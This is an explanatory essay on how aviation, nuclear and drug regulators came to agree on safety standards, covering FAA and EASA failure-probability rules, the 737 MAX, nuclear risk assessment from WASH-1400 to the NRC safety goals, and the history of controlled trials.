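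The FAA's 2022 proposal differed from the European text in several places. It included simpler and sometimes stricter rules on how failures affect an aircraft's structure, and it applied a 1 in 1,000 limit to a wider range of latent failures. Almost every organisation that commented, including Boeing and Airbus, asked for a closer match with Europe, because under two sets of rules manufacturers would have to prove the same design safe twice. The FAA agreed on most points.

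This history gives some support to both Haas and Krasner. Engineers wrote the common criteria years before governments adopted them, as Haas would expect. But by 2022 the remaining dispute was mostly about the cost of having two rules. Europe already had its rule in force and could tolerate the difference more easily than the manufacturers, who had to satisfy both regulators. The United States moved towards the European wording despite having a huge market of its own.

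Some differences remain between the FAA and EASA rules. When manufacturers assess effects on the structure, the FAA requires them to consider all single failures, while EASA excludes failures they can show to be extremely improbable. EASA also has additional criteria for flutter, a dangerous vibration of the wings or tail. The FAA doesn't require manufacturers to eliminate or minimise a latent failure if the aircraft would meet the normal limits with that failure already present. The FAA expects none of these differences to make certification more expensive or change the level of safety.

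### The institutions behind the agreement

Aviation had a regulator long before it had a numerical safety standard, partly because much of the industry wanted to be regulated. In the 1920s, American aviation leaders thought that flying could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. Crashes by careless operators also frightened away the careful operators' customers. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and making traffic rules. From early on, therefore, pilots and aircraft needed government approval before they could fly commercially.

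In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where controllers were not keeping aircraft apart, and all 128 people aboard died. Congress paid for better air traffic control and, after more collisions, created the FAA in 1958. Officials already knew that air traffic was outgrowing the control system, so the disaster mostly gave them the money and authority to act. The collision had no direct connection to the later arguments about failure probabilities.

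In 1944, 52 states signed the Chicago Convention on flights between countries. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency, to set minimum international standards. A country must recognise another's airworthiness certificate if it was issued under requirements at least as strict as those minimums. Countries that can't follow a standard must tell ICAO how their own rules differ.

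The convention made international flying possible without identical national laws, but it did not produce the one in a billion limit. The FAA found no ICAO standards that correspond to its rules on system failures. Under the convention, each country also decides whether its own airlines may register a new type of aircraft. If the FAA has already approved a design, EASA can "validate" that approval by checking the design against the European rules without repeating the whole certification.

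Accident investigators gave the regulators a shared body of evidence. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. It can recommend changes but cannot impose them, and under ICAO's rules its investigations are meant to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. After an Alaska Airlines aircraft crashed in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard, the NTSB traced the loss of control to a part in the tail that had worn out from insufficient lubrication. It recommended that the FAA change its rules so that, as far as possible, wear could not cause a catastrophe. In response, the 2024 rule requires manufacturers to include the necessary inspections in an aircraft's mandatory maintenance limits.

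Reports of near misses provide evidence before anyone dies. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. The FAA and NASA then set up a confidential system that let pilots report mistakes to NASA rather than to the FAA, which might punish them. Without shared records like these, American and European engineers would have had to argue from their own companies' experience.

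### The 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

The single-failure rule should have prevented this, but it applies only to catastrophic conditions. Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The rules allow a major condition to occur up to about once in 100,000 hours and to result from a single failure. A correct calculation could therefore support an unsafe design, because Boeing had chosen the wrong severity at the start. In the accidents, the faulty sensor set off several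 other warnings at once, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. American law allows this, and the agency has long relied on it because manufacturers have far more engineers. In 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. Boeing had also made the software more powerful during development, and the documents it submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. Delegation is probably not the whole explanation, though, because FAA engineers doing the work themselves might have accepted the same assumption about pilots, which the agency's guidance allowed.

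The NTSB had warned the FAA about such assumptions in 2014. After battery fires on another Boeing aircraft, it recommended that certification engineers get written guidance and training to ensure that manufacturers identified and justified the assumptions in their safety assessments. The FAA says its response was the guidance it issued in 2024, more than five years after the first crash. That guidance also implements a 2020 law, passed after the accidents, in which Congress told the FAA to have manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times. Manufacturers must now consider what happens if a crew doesn't react in time. Vincent wanted regulators to go further and keep checking the original assumptions against data from aircraft in service. He said no systematic process did this.

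The crashes also damaged other countries' trust in the FAA. Regulators usually follow the lead of the country that approved the design, but China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash and European regulators followed a day later, while the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, but EASA completed its own review, including test flights, before approving it in January 2021. China waited until December 2021. EASA also announced that it would examine later Boeing designs more closely and rely less on the FAA's findings.

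The American and European rules on system failures became more alike over the same years. Closer wording could spare manufacturers from having to meet two different rules, but it gave EASA no reason to trust the FAA's judgment that an aircraft complied. The dispute over the 737 MAX illustrates the OECD's point that mutual recognition depends on trust between regulators, because it was about whether the FAA had checked Boeing's work properly.

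## Why did nuclear engineers take decades to agree on how safe is safe enough?

British regulators could base Concorde's limit on the accident record of airliners already in service, but nuclear engineers in the 1950s had almost no record to use because hardly any commercial reactors were running. For decades they disagreed about whether anyone could calculate the probability of an accident that had never happened, and whether a regulator should trust the result. In the United States they eventually agreed to do the calculation and weigh it alongside other evidence. The government adopted a numerical safety goal in 1986 but did not require reactors to meet it to get a licence.

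### Barriers, distance and guesses

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated American nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974. Its engineers started from "design-basis accidents", which were accidents they considered credible, such as a burst cooling pipe or the loss of outside electricity. They ignored events they thought too unlikely, such as a meteor strike. A designer had to show, using pessimistic assumptions, that the reactor would survive each design-basis accident. The AEC's engineers also wanted defence in depth, meaning several barriers between the fuel and the public, so that if one failed another would hold. The last barrier is the containment building, a heavy shell around the reactor.

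This approach needed no probabilities, but it couldn't tell anyone how much protection was enough. In the late 1940s a committee of AEC advisers under the physicist Edward Teller relied on distance. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, gives the committee's formula for the empty zone around a reactor:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

A 250,000-kilowatt reactor at Hanford, the government's plutonium production site in Washington state, needed a zone around it with a radius of 5 miles. A 3-million-kilowatt reactor, with roughly the heat output of many later power reactors, would have needed a radius of 17 miles. Hanford was vast and remote, but the zones around its reactors extended past its boundary.

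In 1950 the committee said it would stop worrying if somebody could show that the chance of a disaster was one in a million. General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried to show this. In 1953 its head of statistics at Hanford proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions, estimating the probability of each and combining them. Eight months later the company concluded it couldn't get realistic figures. Its staff struggled to imagine every path to failure, and the statisticians didn't know reactors, nor did the engineers know statistics.

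The AEC could estimate the consequences of an accident more easily than its probability. In 1957, while Congress was writing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in a study known as WASH-740 that an accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion in damage if a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and its emergency cooling and containment then both failed. The AEC polled experts on how likely this was, and some refused to answer because giving a number would imply that one could exist. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the AEC settled on roughly one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), but admitted that nobody knew or ever would know the exact figure. Thomas Wellock is the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work.

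Opponents of nuclear power quoted the estimated deaths but ignored the odds. In 1964 the AEC's supporters in Congress asked for an update, hoping that newer safety systems would improve the result. But reactors had grown, so the estimated consequences were worse, with perhaps 45,000 deaths in the worst case. The AEC then looked for probabilities low enough to make this less alarming. From the short operating record, a contractor could conclude only that the chance of a major accident was at most one in 500 per reactor-year, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which combined failure data with judgement, put the chance between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. (Bartel attributes this range to the contractor, while Wellock treats it as separate work.) Across the two estimates, the highest and lowest figures differed by a factor of 20 trillion. AEC staff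 considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

### The molten core

Until 1966 the AEC could answer such worries by saying that the containment building would hold in the radioactivity whatever happened inside. But a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and without cooling it melts. That year, experts reviewing two large reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, recognised that a molten core might burn through the steel vessel around it and then breach the containment. They called this the China syndrome, after a joke about how far down the core would go. A single loss of cooling might defeat all the barriers in turn, so they were less independent than they had seemed.

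Some members of the AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, its panel of outside experts, wanted stronger containment and a greater variety of safety systems. GE wanted to make the emergency cooling so reliable that the core would never melt, and to judge the design by its probability of failure. The AEC refused to relax its containment requirements in return for more reliable cooling. Clifford Beck, an AEC adviser, replied that GE undervalued having different kinds of defence. But an AEC task force accepted GE's argument about cooling, and the agency moved research money from molten cores to emergency cooling. Its 1965 draft design rules had required the containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin".

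Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw that engineers could no longer claim that the worst accident would harm nobody outside the plant. They had to claim instead that it was very improbable, and they had no reliable way to calculate how improbable.

In Britain, F. R. Farmer proposed in 1967 that regulators stop dividing accidents into credible and incredible ones, and instead plot every accident's probability against the amount of radioactive iodine it would release. A reactor would be acceptable if its accidents stayed below a limiting curve. Suppose the curve allows a release of 1,000 units once in 10,000 years. If only the average amount released mattered, it would also allow 1 million units once in 10 million years. Farmer made his curve stricter than this for large releases because he thought the public minded one big accident more than many small ones, so its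 shape reflected a judgement about acceptable risk.

Two years later the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared nuclear power with other hazards that people accept and asked "How safe is safe enough?" By his calculations nuclear power was safer than almost any other technology. Later researchers found that people's attitudes to risk were more complicated than he had assumed and depended partly on whether they trusted the experts.

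### One in a thousand or one in 400 trillion

In an emergency, the control system stops a reactor by driving rods into its core, which engineers call a scram. Each plant needs a scram about once a year because of ordinary mishaps, such as an interruption in the water supply. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the advisory committee, estimated that scrams failed about once in 1,000 attempts. At that rate, if the country built 1,000 reactors, about one a year would fail to shut down when it needed to.

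GE put the chance of the event at less than one in 400 trillion, and all four American reactor manufacturers said it wasn't credible. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, called GE's figure "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated the chance at between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards easily produces figures like GE's but, as with an aircraft's two flight computers, the result is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Epler had allowed for causes that could disable several safeguards at once, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing fault. A manufacturing fault had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

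The quarrel over failed shutdowns prompted AEC staff to write down an informal goal of one major accident per million reactor-years, with a limit of one per 10 million for any one type of accident. Nobody could check that limit by experience, because by the rule of three it would take 30 million reactor-years without a failed shutdown to support it. Engineers and regulators took another 15 years to settle the dispute.

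### How a fault tree works

By then engineers had a better way to organise the calculation that GE had attempted at Hanford. In 1962 Bell Labs had devised fault trees for the American missile programme, which are the diagrams of failures that aircraft manufacturers also use. An "and" gate joins events that must all happen to cause a failure, and an "or" gate joins events when any one of them is enough.

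Suppose that a reactor needs one working pump to cool its core. It has a main pump and a backup, and the backup runs on a diesel generator. Cooling fails if the main pump fails *and* the backup is unavailable. The backup is unavailable if the backup pump *or* the generator fails. Each pump fails 1 time in 100 when needed and the generator 2 times in 100, all independently. Then:

backup unavailable = 0.01 + 0.02 − (0.01 × 0.02) = 0.0298

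cooling fails = 0.01 × 0.0298 = 0.000298

The subtraction avoids double-counting the cases where the backup pump and generator both fail. Cooling fails about 3 times in 10,000. The generator is involved in two-thirds of those failures, so a second generator would help more than a better backup pump.

Now suppose that the main pump runs on the same generator. If the generator fails, both pumps stop. If it works, cooling fails only when both pumps break:

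cooling fails = 0.02 + 0.98 × (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0201

Every component is as reliable as before, but the system now fails 67 times as often. An analyst who missed the shared generator would still report 3 in 10,000. The tree makes shared causes easier to see only if somebody thinks of them. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 electrical cables, including 628 that were important to safety. Operators had to make emergency repairs before they could shut the reactor down safely.

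### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC was sceptical of fault trees and began using them more because of political pressure than technical progress. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the suppressed update of WASH-740. The AEC refused but promised him a new study. In 1971 a court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reports, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know why the AEC dismissed the worst accidents as not credible. In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability of a major accident as well as its consequences.

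People inside the agency wanted the study for different reasons. The general manager hoped it would "bury" WASH-740. Saul Levine, who ran the work day to day, wanted a tool that regulators could use to resolve questions such as the failed shutdowns. Commissioner James Ramey, a strong supporter of nuclear power, feared bad publicity and said he was against the study if it showed the loss of even one life. He agreed to it in May 1973, after Rasmussen gave a rough estimate that the chance of a core melt that seriously harmed people's health was one in a million. Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then, so the estimate was mostly judgement.

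The study, known as WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates accident risk by combining the probabilities of chains of failures. Its main innovation was combining fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. Analysts use fault trees to calculate the probability at each branch. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and cooling then fails in 3 of every 10,000 breaks, this sequence melts the core 3 times in 10 million reactor-years. If the containment fails in a tenth of those cases, radioactivity escapes 3 times in 100 million reactor-years. Analysts repeat this for every sequence they can identify, add up the results and estimate how many people each release would harm. Nearly 60 experts did this for two reactors.

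The draft of August 1974 surprised even Rasmussen. It put the probability of an accident at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, roughly 60 times higher than the one in a million that regulators had long assumed. At that rate, 1,000 reactors would have an accident about every 17 years, though most accidents would do much less harm than WASH-740 had suggested. The biggest contributors to the risk were small leaks of cooling water, human error and shared causes of failure, rather than the huge pipe breaks that engineers had designed for. The calculation changed its own team's view of where the danger lay, which a public relations exercise would not have done.

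### Repudiation and recovery

When the NRC published the final study in October 1975, critics focused on its executive summary. The summary compared nuclear accidents with air crashes and natural disasters, whose frequency people could count, as if the nuclear figures were equally reliable. Representative Morris Udall held hearings, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

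The Lewis committee endorsed fault trees and the study's account of how accidents unfold, but found that the study understated its uncertainty, relied on over-optimistic assumptions about evacuation, and did not deal properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. The study also covered only accidents at full power. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* records that the committee called some calculations "indefensible". In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and warned against using the absolute risk figures uncritically. Newspapers reported this as a rejection of the whole study, and an official later recalled its "chilling effect" on staff who used the method.

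Two months later, on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps didn't deliver water because of a maintenance error. A relief valve opened as it should, but then stuck open. The control panel indicated that it had closed, so the operators didn't realise cooling water was escaping, and they shut down pumps that the reactor needed. Part of the core melted. The containment held most of the radioactivity, and the health effects were negligible.

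WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as major routes to a meltdown, and after Three Mile Island, official inquiries called for more risk assessment. But the study hadn't predicted the accident's exact sequence and had analysed a different reactor design. A single accident also couldn't confirm a rate of one in 17,000. Three Mile Island supported the study's list of dangers much better than its probabilities, and the list was enough to revive the method. The accident was a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that puts a risk on the political agenda. It could help risk assessment because engineers had already developed the method, which was still available to regulators even though critics had discredited the numbers.

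Other specialists then filled some of the gaps the Lewis committee had found, with new studies of earthquakes, fires and human error. A German team applied similar techniques to the Biblis plant and got similar results. In 1990 the NRC assessed five American plants with 15 more years of data and found a similar pattern, with somewhat lower risks.

### What the 1986 goals require

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed a trial set of numerical safety goals. Industry groups offered alternatives, and the NRC held two workshops, then tested a draft policy for two years. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the process up to the final policy in August 1986.

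The policy has two goals in words. Nuclear plants should not add significantly to any individual's risk of death or illness, and their risks to society should be comparable to or lower than those of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives support these goals:

| Risk from the plant | People considered | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt death from a reactor accident | An average individual within 1 mile of the site | 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from other accidents |
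| Death from cancer caused by the plant | The population within 10 miles | 0.1% of the cancer death risk from all other causes |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than a thousandth to its near neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. If one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, for example, a plant could add an annual risk of no more than one in 2 million. The NRC thought this was low enough for people living near a plant to have no special concern. It had to decide how much risk was acceptable, because no measurement could determine that. Many people in the industry had wanted a limit of 1%, which is ten times higher.

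The NRC's drafts included a limit of one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years, but its final policy left this out. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, had proposed a similar limit in 1981 so that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island would be several decades apart. The policy did suggest that a large release of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define "large". NRC staff worked on a definition for several years and found that any version would be far stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent. The NRC abandoned the effort in 1993.

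It used two simpler targets instead. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and if it does happen, the containment should fail less than one time in ten. Together these allow a failure of both once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times the rate suggested for a large release. The advisory committee liked the split because it would prevent a plant from having excellent protection for the core but weak containment. As in Sunstein's account, engineers could agree on the targets for different reasons. Those who trusted barriers could support the split because it kept the barriers separate, and those who trusted calculation because it gave each barrier a number.

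The legal standard for a licence in America is "adequate protection" of the public, not any of these figures. The NRC presumes that a plant meets this standard if it complies with the regulations. In 1990 the agency said that the uncertainties were still too large to use numerical objectives as licensing requirements. Its staff instead use the objectives to judge whether the regulations are good enough and whether a proposed improvement would reduce risk enough to justify its cost.

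### Using both methods

In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment in all its regulatory work, as far as the methods and data allowed. The assessments had to complement the older rules and support defence in depth. In 1998 the agency issued guidance on using them for plants that wanted to change their licence terms. The two camps had found a workable division of labour, in which analysts look for the accidents that matter most and layers of protection guard against whatever the analysts miss.

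Risk analysis can still miss a lot. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, pointed to two Tennessee plants with the same owner and the same Westinghouse design. Analysts originally calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at one than at the other, then after some recalculation, twice as likely. A twofold difference might be real, but the earlier figure suggests that analysts' choices can affect the result more than the machinery does. In 2011, an earthquake caused a tsunami that disabled the cooling at Fukushima in Japan. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a review of Wellock's history of the subject, noted that the earthquake was larger than experts had thought possible on that fault, so it didn't fit the pattern of small failures that risk analysts had learned to expect.

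New reactor designs have reopened the argument because they have little operating data. In 2021 the NRC's chairman, Christopher Hanson, said that the rules for them should use risk assessment, but that defence in depth was needed where data was missing (Behr, 2021, *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate*). The NRC approved those rules in March 2026. They are optional and rely on risk assessment much more than the older ones. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) explains that applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, so even the rules that rely most on probabilities don't impose one number on everybody. In July the agency proposed rewriting much of the rest of its licensing system, with more alternatives to its prescriptive requirements, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

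### Peer review instead of a common limit

Calculations are weakest at capturing how well people run a plant. When the advisory committee suggested targets in 1987, it wanted to include one for the quality of operation but couldn't say what that target should be. In 1990 the NRC accepted that good operation was vital to safety and that nobody could quantify it the way they could the other objectives.

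The industry had already begun to deal with this through inspections by its own people. In 1979, after Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced teams to examine how each plant trains its staff, maintains equipment and responds to mistakes. Operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, in 1989 after Chernobyl. Companies had reason to care about each other's plants because an accident at one could turn the public against all of them. The reviews are largely confidential, which helps staff speak frankly but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the reviewers are strict enough.

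Governments also chose peer review. In 1994 they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which had 98 parties by December 2025, according to *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in the United Nations system. Each party must have a nuclear regulator, assess the safety of its plants and prepare for emergencies. The parties normally meet at least every three years to report on this work. They send each other written questions, discuss the answers and agree on a review of each country, but they cannot force a country to change.

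The treaty sets no limit on the probability of an accident. Its preamble, in the copy published by the nuclear non-profit NTI, commits states to fundamental principles rather than "detailed safety standards". *Nuclear Safety*, a 1993 report by the congressional watchdog GAO, explains why, though the treaty was still a draft at the time. Governments regarded nuclear regulation as a national responsibility, and they wanted to attract countries whose Soviet-designed reactors lacked basic safety features. A strict technical standard might have kept out the countries with the most dangerous plants.

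The bargaining model helps explain the contrast with aviation. An airliner has to satisfy regulators wherever its operators want to fly it, but a reactor stays in one country, so governments lose less by keeping separate rules. Radiation can cross borders, so neighbouring countries have reason to ask questions about a reactor, but they can't withhold its licence. In 2015, after Fukushima, the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety unanimously adopted a declaration on preventing accidents and limiting their effects, but chose not to make it legally binding. The IAEA says the convention has improved safety. It bases this mainly on countries assessing themselves and sharing experience, and doesn't report a measured fall in accident risk.

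Nuclear engineers therefore agreed mainly on methods. They accept fault trees, event trees and defence in depth, and specialists in different countries can follow each other's calculations. They agree on some of the facts, including the importance of small leaks and human error, but much less on the probability of an accident at a particular plant. The United States stated an acceptable level of risk but did not make meeting it a condition for a licence, and the convention's parties did not commit to a common figure. Even complete technical agreement might not have settled the public dispute. Wellock told Behr that numbers don't persuade people, and that "it's much more about trust."

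## How did controlled trials become the standard for approving medicines?

Regulators of medicines made controlled trials a legal condition for selling a drug, whereas nuclear regulators came to share ways of studying accidents without requiring reactors to meet the same numerical standard. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, then compare the results. In 1945, few doctors had seen such a trial. By the 1970s, companies normally had to run controlled trials before they could sell a new drug in the United States.

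### Experience, the laboratory and statistics

In the 1940s, most doctors judged a drug by giving it to patients and watching what happened. They published case series, which are reports on patients who all had the same treatment. Many believed that a good doctor fitted the treatment to the patient, and that average results from other patients were a poor guide to treating an individual. They also disliked withholding a promising drug.

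Pharmacologists trusted the laboratory, where they could measure the dose and keep everything else the same. In May 1940, researchers at Oxford gave eight mice a lethal dose of bacteria and treated four with penicillin. The four untreated mice died. Howard Florey, who led the work, had no use for statistics. *The Aspirin Foundation Scientific Conference* reports that he used to say his patients were either all dead or all alive.

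The statisticians' best-known advocate was Austin Bradford Hill, who taught medical statistics in London and wanted patients assigned to treatments at random. He argued for controlled trials for at least a decade. *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health* notes that many British doctors rejected randomisation at the time. Hill later recalled leaving the word "randomisation" out of a 1937 series of articles for doctors because he thought it might scare them off.

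Who was right depended on the drug and the disease. Tuberculosis of the membranes around the brain killed almost everyone who had it, so doctors could credit a new drug with any survivors. Tuberculosis of the lungs was much less predictable. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* explains that it had many stages, which responded differently to treatment. Patients sometimes recovered from very advanced disease without any drug, so a doctor with 50 successful cases might have found a cure or might have been lucky. Penicillin and streptomycin had led doctors to expect that a good drug's benefits would be clear after a few dozen patients, but later drugs for cancer and heart disease rarely had such large effects, which strengthened the statisticians' case.

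### The streptomycin trial

American scientists discovered streptomycin in 1944, and it protected guinea pigs against tuberculosis. Britain could afford only enough for 55 patients. Hill argued that since most patients would go without it anyway, it would be unethical not to compare it with bed rest, the standard treatment. *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* reports that the planners limited the trial to patients aged 15 to 30 with recent, rapidly advancing disease in both lungs. This made the two groups more alike from the start.

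In 1948 the Medical Research Council, which funds British medical research, published the results of a trial comparing 55 patients on streptomycin and bed rest with 52 on bed rest alone.

| After six months | Streptomycin (55 patients) | Bed rest alone (52 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Considerable improvement on X-ray | 28 (51%) | 4 (8%) |
| Slight or moderate improvement | 10 (18%) | 13 (25%) |
| No change or worse | 13 (24%) | 21 (40%) |
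| Died | 4 (7%) | 14 (27%) |

Seventeen of the patients on bed rest improved. If a doctor had given those 17 a useless drug, he could have published an encouraging case series. The control group showed how many patients would have improved without streptomycin, so the researchers could credit the drug only with the difference between the groups.

A control group can still mislead if doctors choose who goes into it. Suppose a drug does nothing. Half the patients have mild disease, of whom 10% will die, and half have severe disease, of whom 40% will die. Doctors hope the drug works and, perhaps without noticing, give it mostly to patients they expect to do well. If the treated group is 70% mild and the control group 30% mild, the death rates are:

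treated: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%

control: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%

The useless drug appears to save 12 patients in every 100. Analysts could correct for the severity of each case if they had recorded it, but they can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

Hill prevented this by using random numbers to set the order of treatments and sealing each assignment in an envelope with only the hospital's name and a number on the outside. Doctors had to decide whether to admit a patient before they knew which treatment the patient would get. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* explains that a doctor who can guess the next assignment may describe the trial differently to a patient or wait for a healthier one. Concealing the assignments mattered as much as the random numbers, and the James Lind Library's *Streptomycin treatment of pulmonary tuberculosis*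 calls the 1948 report a landmark largely because it described the concealment in detail.

Randomisation can still produce unequal groups, but anyone can calculate how likely a result would be by chance alone. Eighteen of the 107 patients died within six months. If streptomycin had made no difference, the same 18 would have died whichever group they were in, and only the random assignments in the envelopes would have determined how many of them were on the drug. The expected number is about nine, and the probability of four or fewer is about 0.6%. This calculation is not possible for a case series, because nobody knows how the patients came to be in it.

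The control patients got no dummy injections, so some of the benefit could in principle have come from the patients' expectations, though that is an unlikely explanation for ten fewer deaths. The specialists who read the X-rays didn't know which patients had received the drug, so their hopes couldn't bias their readings. The benefit also shrank over time. After a year, 12 of the treated patients and 24 of the controls had died, and the bacteria in many treated patients had become resistant to streptomycin.

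### Two disasters and two laws

American law came to require this kind of evidence in two steps. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an effective drug against bacterial infections, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company checked the liquid's flavour and appearance but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

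In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This made the default more restrictive, a change that some people now propose for AI models. A company could still start selling if the FDA did not object within a set time, normally 60 days, and the law didn't specify which tests companies had to do. But officials could delay a drug by asking for more data, according to the FDA's history of clinical trials.

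Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, used that power against thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. An American company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, and Kelsey repeatedly asked the company for more data. In late 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected some 10,000 children worldwide. The company later withdrew its application.

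Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and his bill had stalled until thalidomide revived it. President Kennedy signed the resulting amendments on 10 October 1962, according to RAPS's *FDA marks half century of regulation*. A company now had to wait for the FDA's approval, and had to provide evidence that its drug was safe and "substantial evidence" that it worked.

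The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with the harm thalidomide caused, since the drug worked as a sedative. Kelsey had also been able to keep it off the American market under the existing safety law. The disaster helped advance an idea that specialists had already worked out, as Three Mile Island later did for risk assessment. Academic pharmacologists, including Louis Lasagna of Johns Hopkins University, had told Kefauver's committee that many drugs on sale had never had a proper test.

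FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) quotes the legal definition of substantial evidence, which is still in force. It means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. Congress therefore let specialists decide what counted as a good investigation. The FDA's regulations set out the details, such as how researchers choose a control group, assign patients to treatments and avoid bias. Researchers usually meet these requirements by randomising patients, but they don't have to. The regulations also allow comparison with earlier patients, which can be convincing if the course of the disease is well known and the drug's effect is very large.

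### Testing the drugs already on sale

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. About 4,000 were still on the market. In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and the academy set up 30 panels of six experts. The FDA says that by 1969 the panels had considered about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. Only 12% of the drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed.

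Companies could then drop claims, change a product or send in better evidence, which allowed many more drugs to pass. By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with final decisions on the other 167 still pending. Almost a third had failed, although doctors had been prescribing many of them for years. The panels had used their own clinical judgement as well as controlled trials, because nobody had run trials for many of the older drugs, so the figures are a rougher measure than they look.

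The review led to a legal test of whether clinical experience still counted. The panels rejected Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics made by Upjohn, and the company went to court, citing the drug's wide use by doctors. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that commercial success was not substantial evidence. That year the FDA also published its first detailed definition of a well-controlled study, and in 1973 the Supreme Court upheld the agency's approach.

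### Did doctors change their minds?

In *The Progress of Experiment* (1997), the historian Harry Marks described a loose alliance of American doctors, pharmacologists and officials whom he called therapeutic reformers. They distrusted drug companies' claims and at first relied on committees of eminent doctors to judge them. After the Second World War they increasingly trusted controlled experiments, whose results depended less on any one doctor's authority. In Marks's account, the reformers accepted the method before the law required it, though many practising doctors never fully shared their view.

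Daniel Carpenter gave the regulator a larger role. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argued that the FDA's ability to refuse a drug gave it influence over research done long before any application. Companies designed their studies to satisfy the agency, and researchers everywhere adopted its vocabulary, including the three phases of human trials. Carpenter also found that FDA reviewers began asking about effectiveness in the 1950s, before Congress required it. The FDA's power rested partly on its reputation among scientists, so in his account persuasion and compulsion aren't fully separate.

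The streptomycin trial is good evidence that persuasion helped establish controlled trials, because no British law required the trial and Britain had no official body reviewing new drugs before sale until the 1960s. It also shows the limits of persuasion, because randomisation became acceptable only because streptomycin was in short supply.

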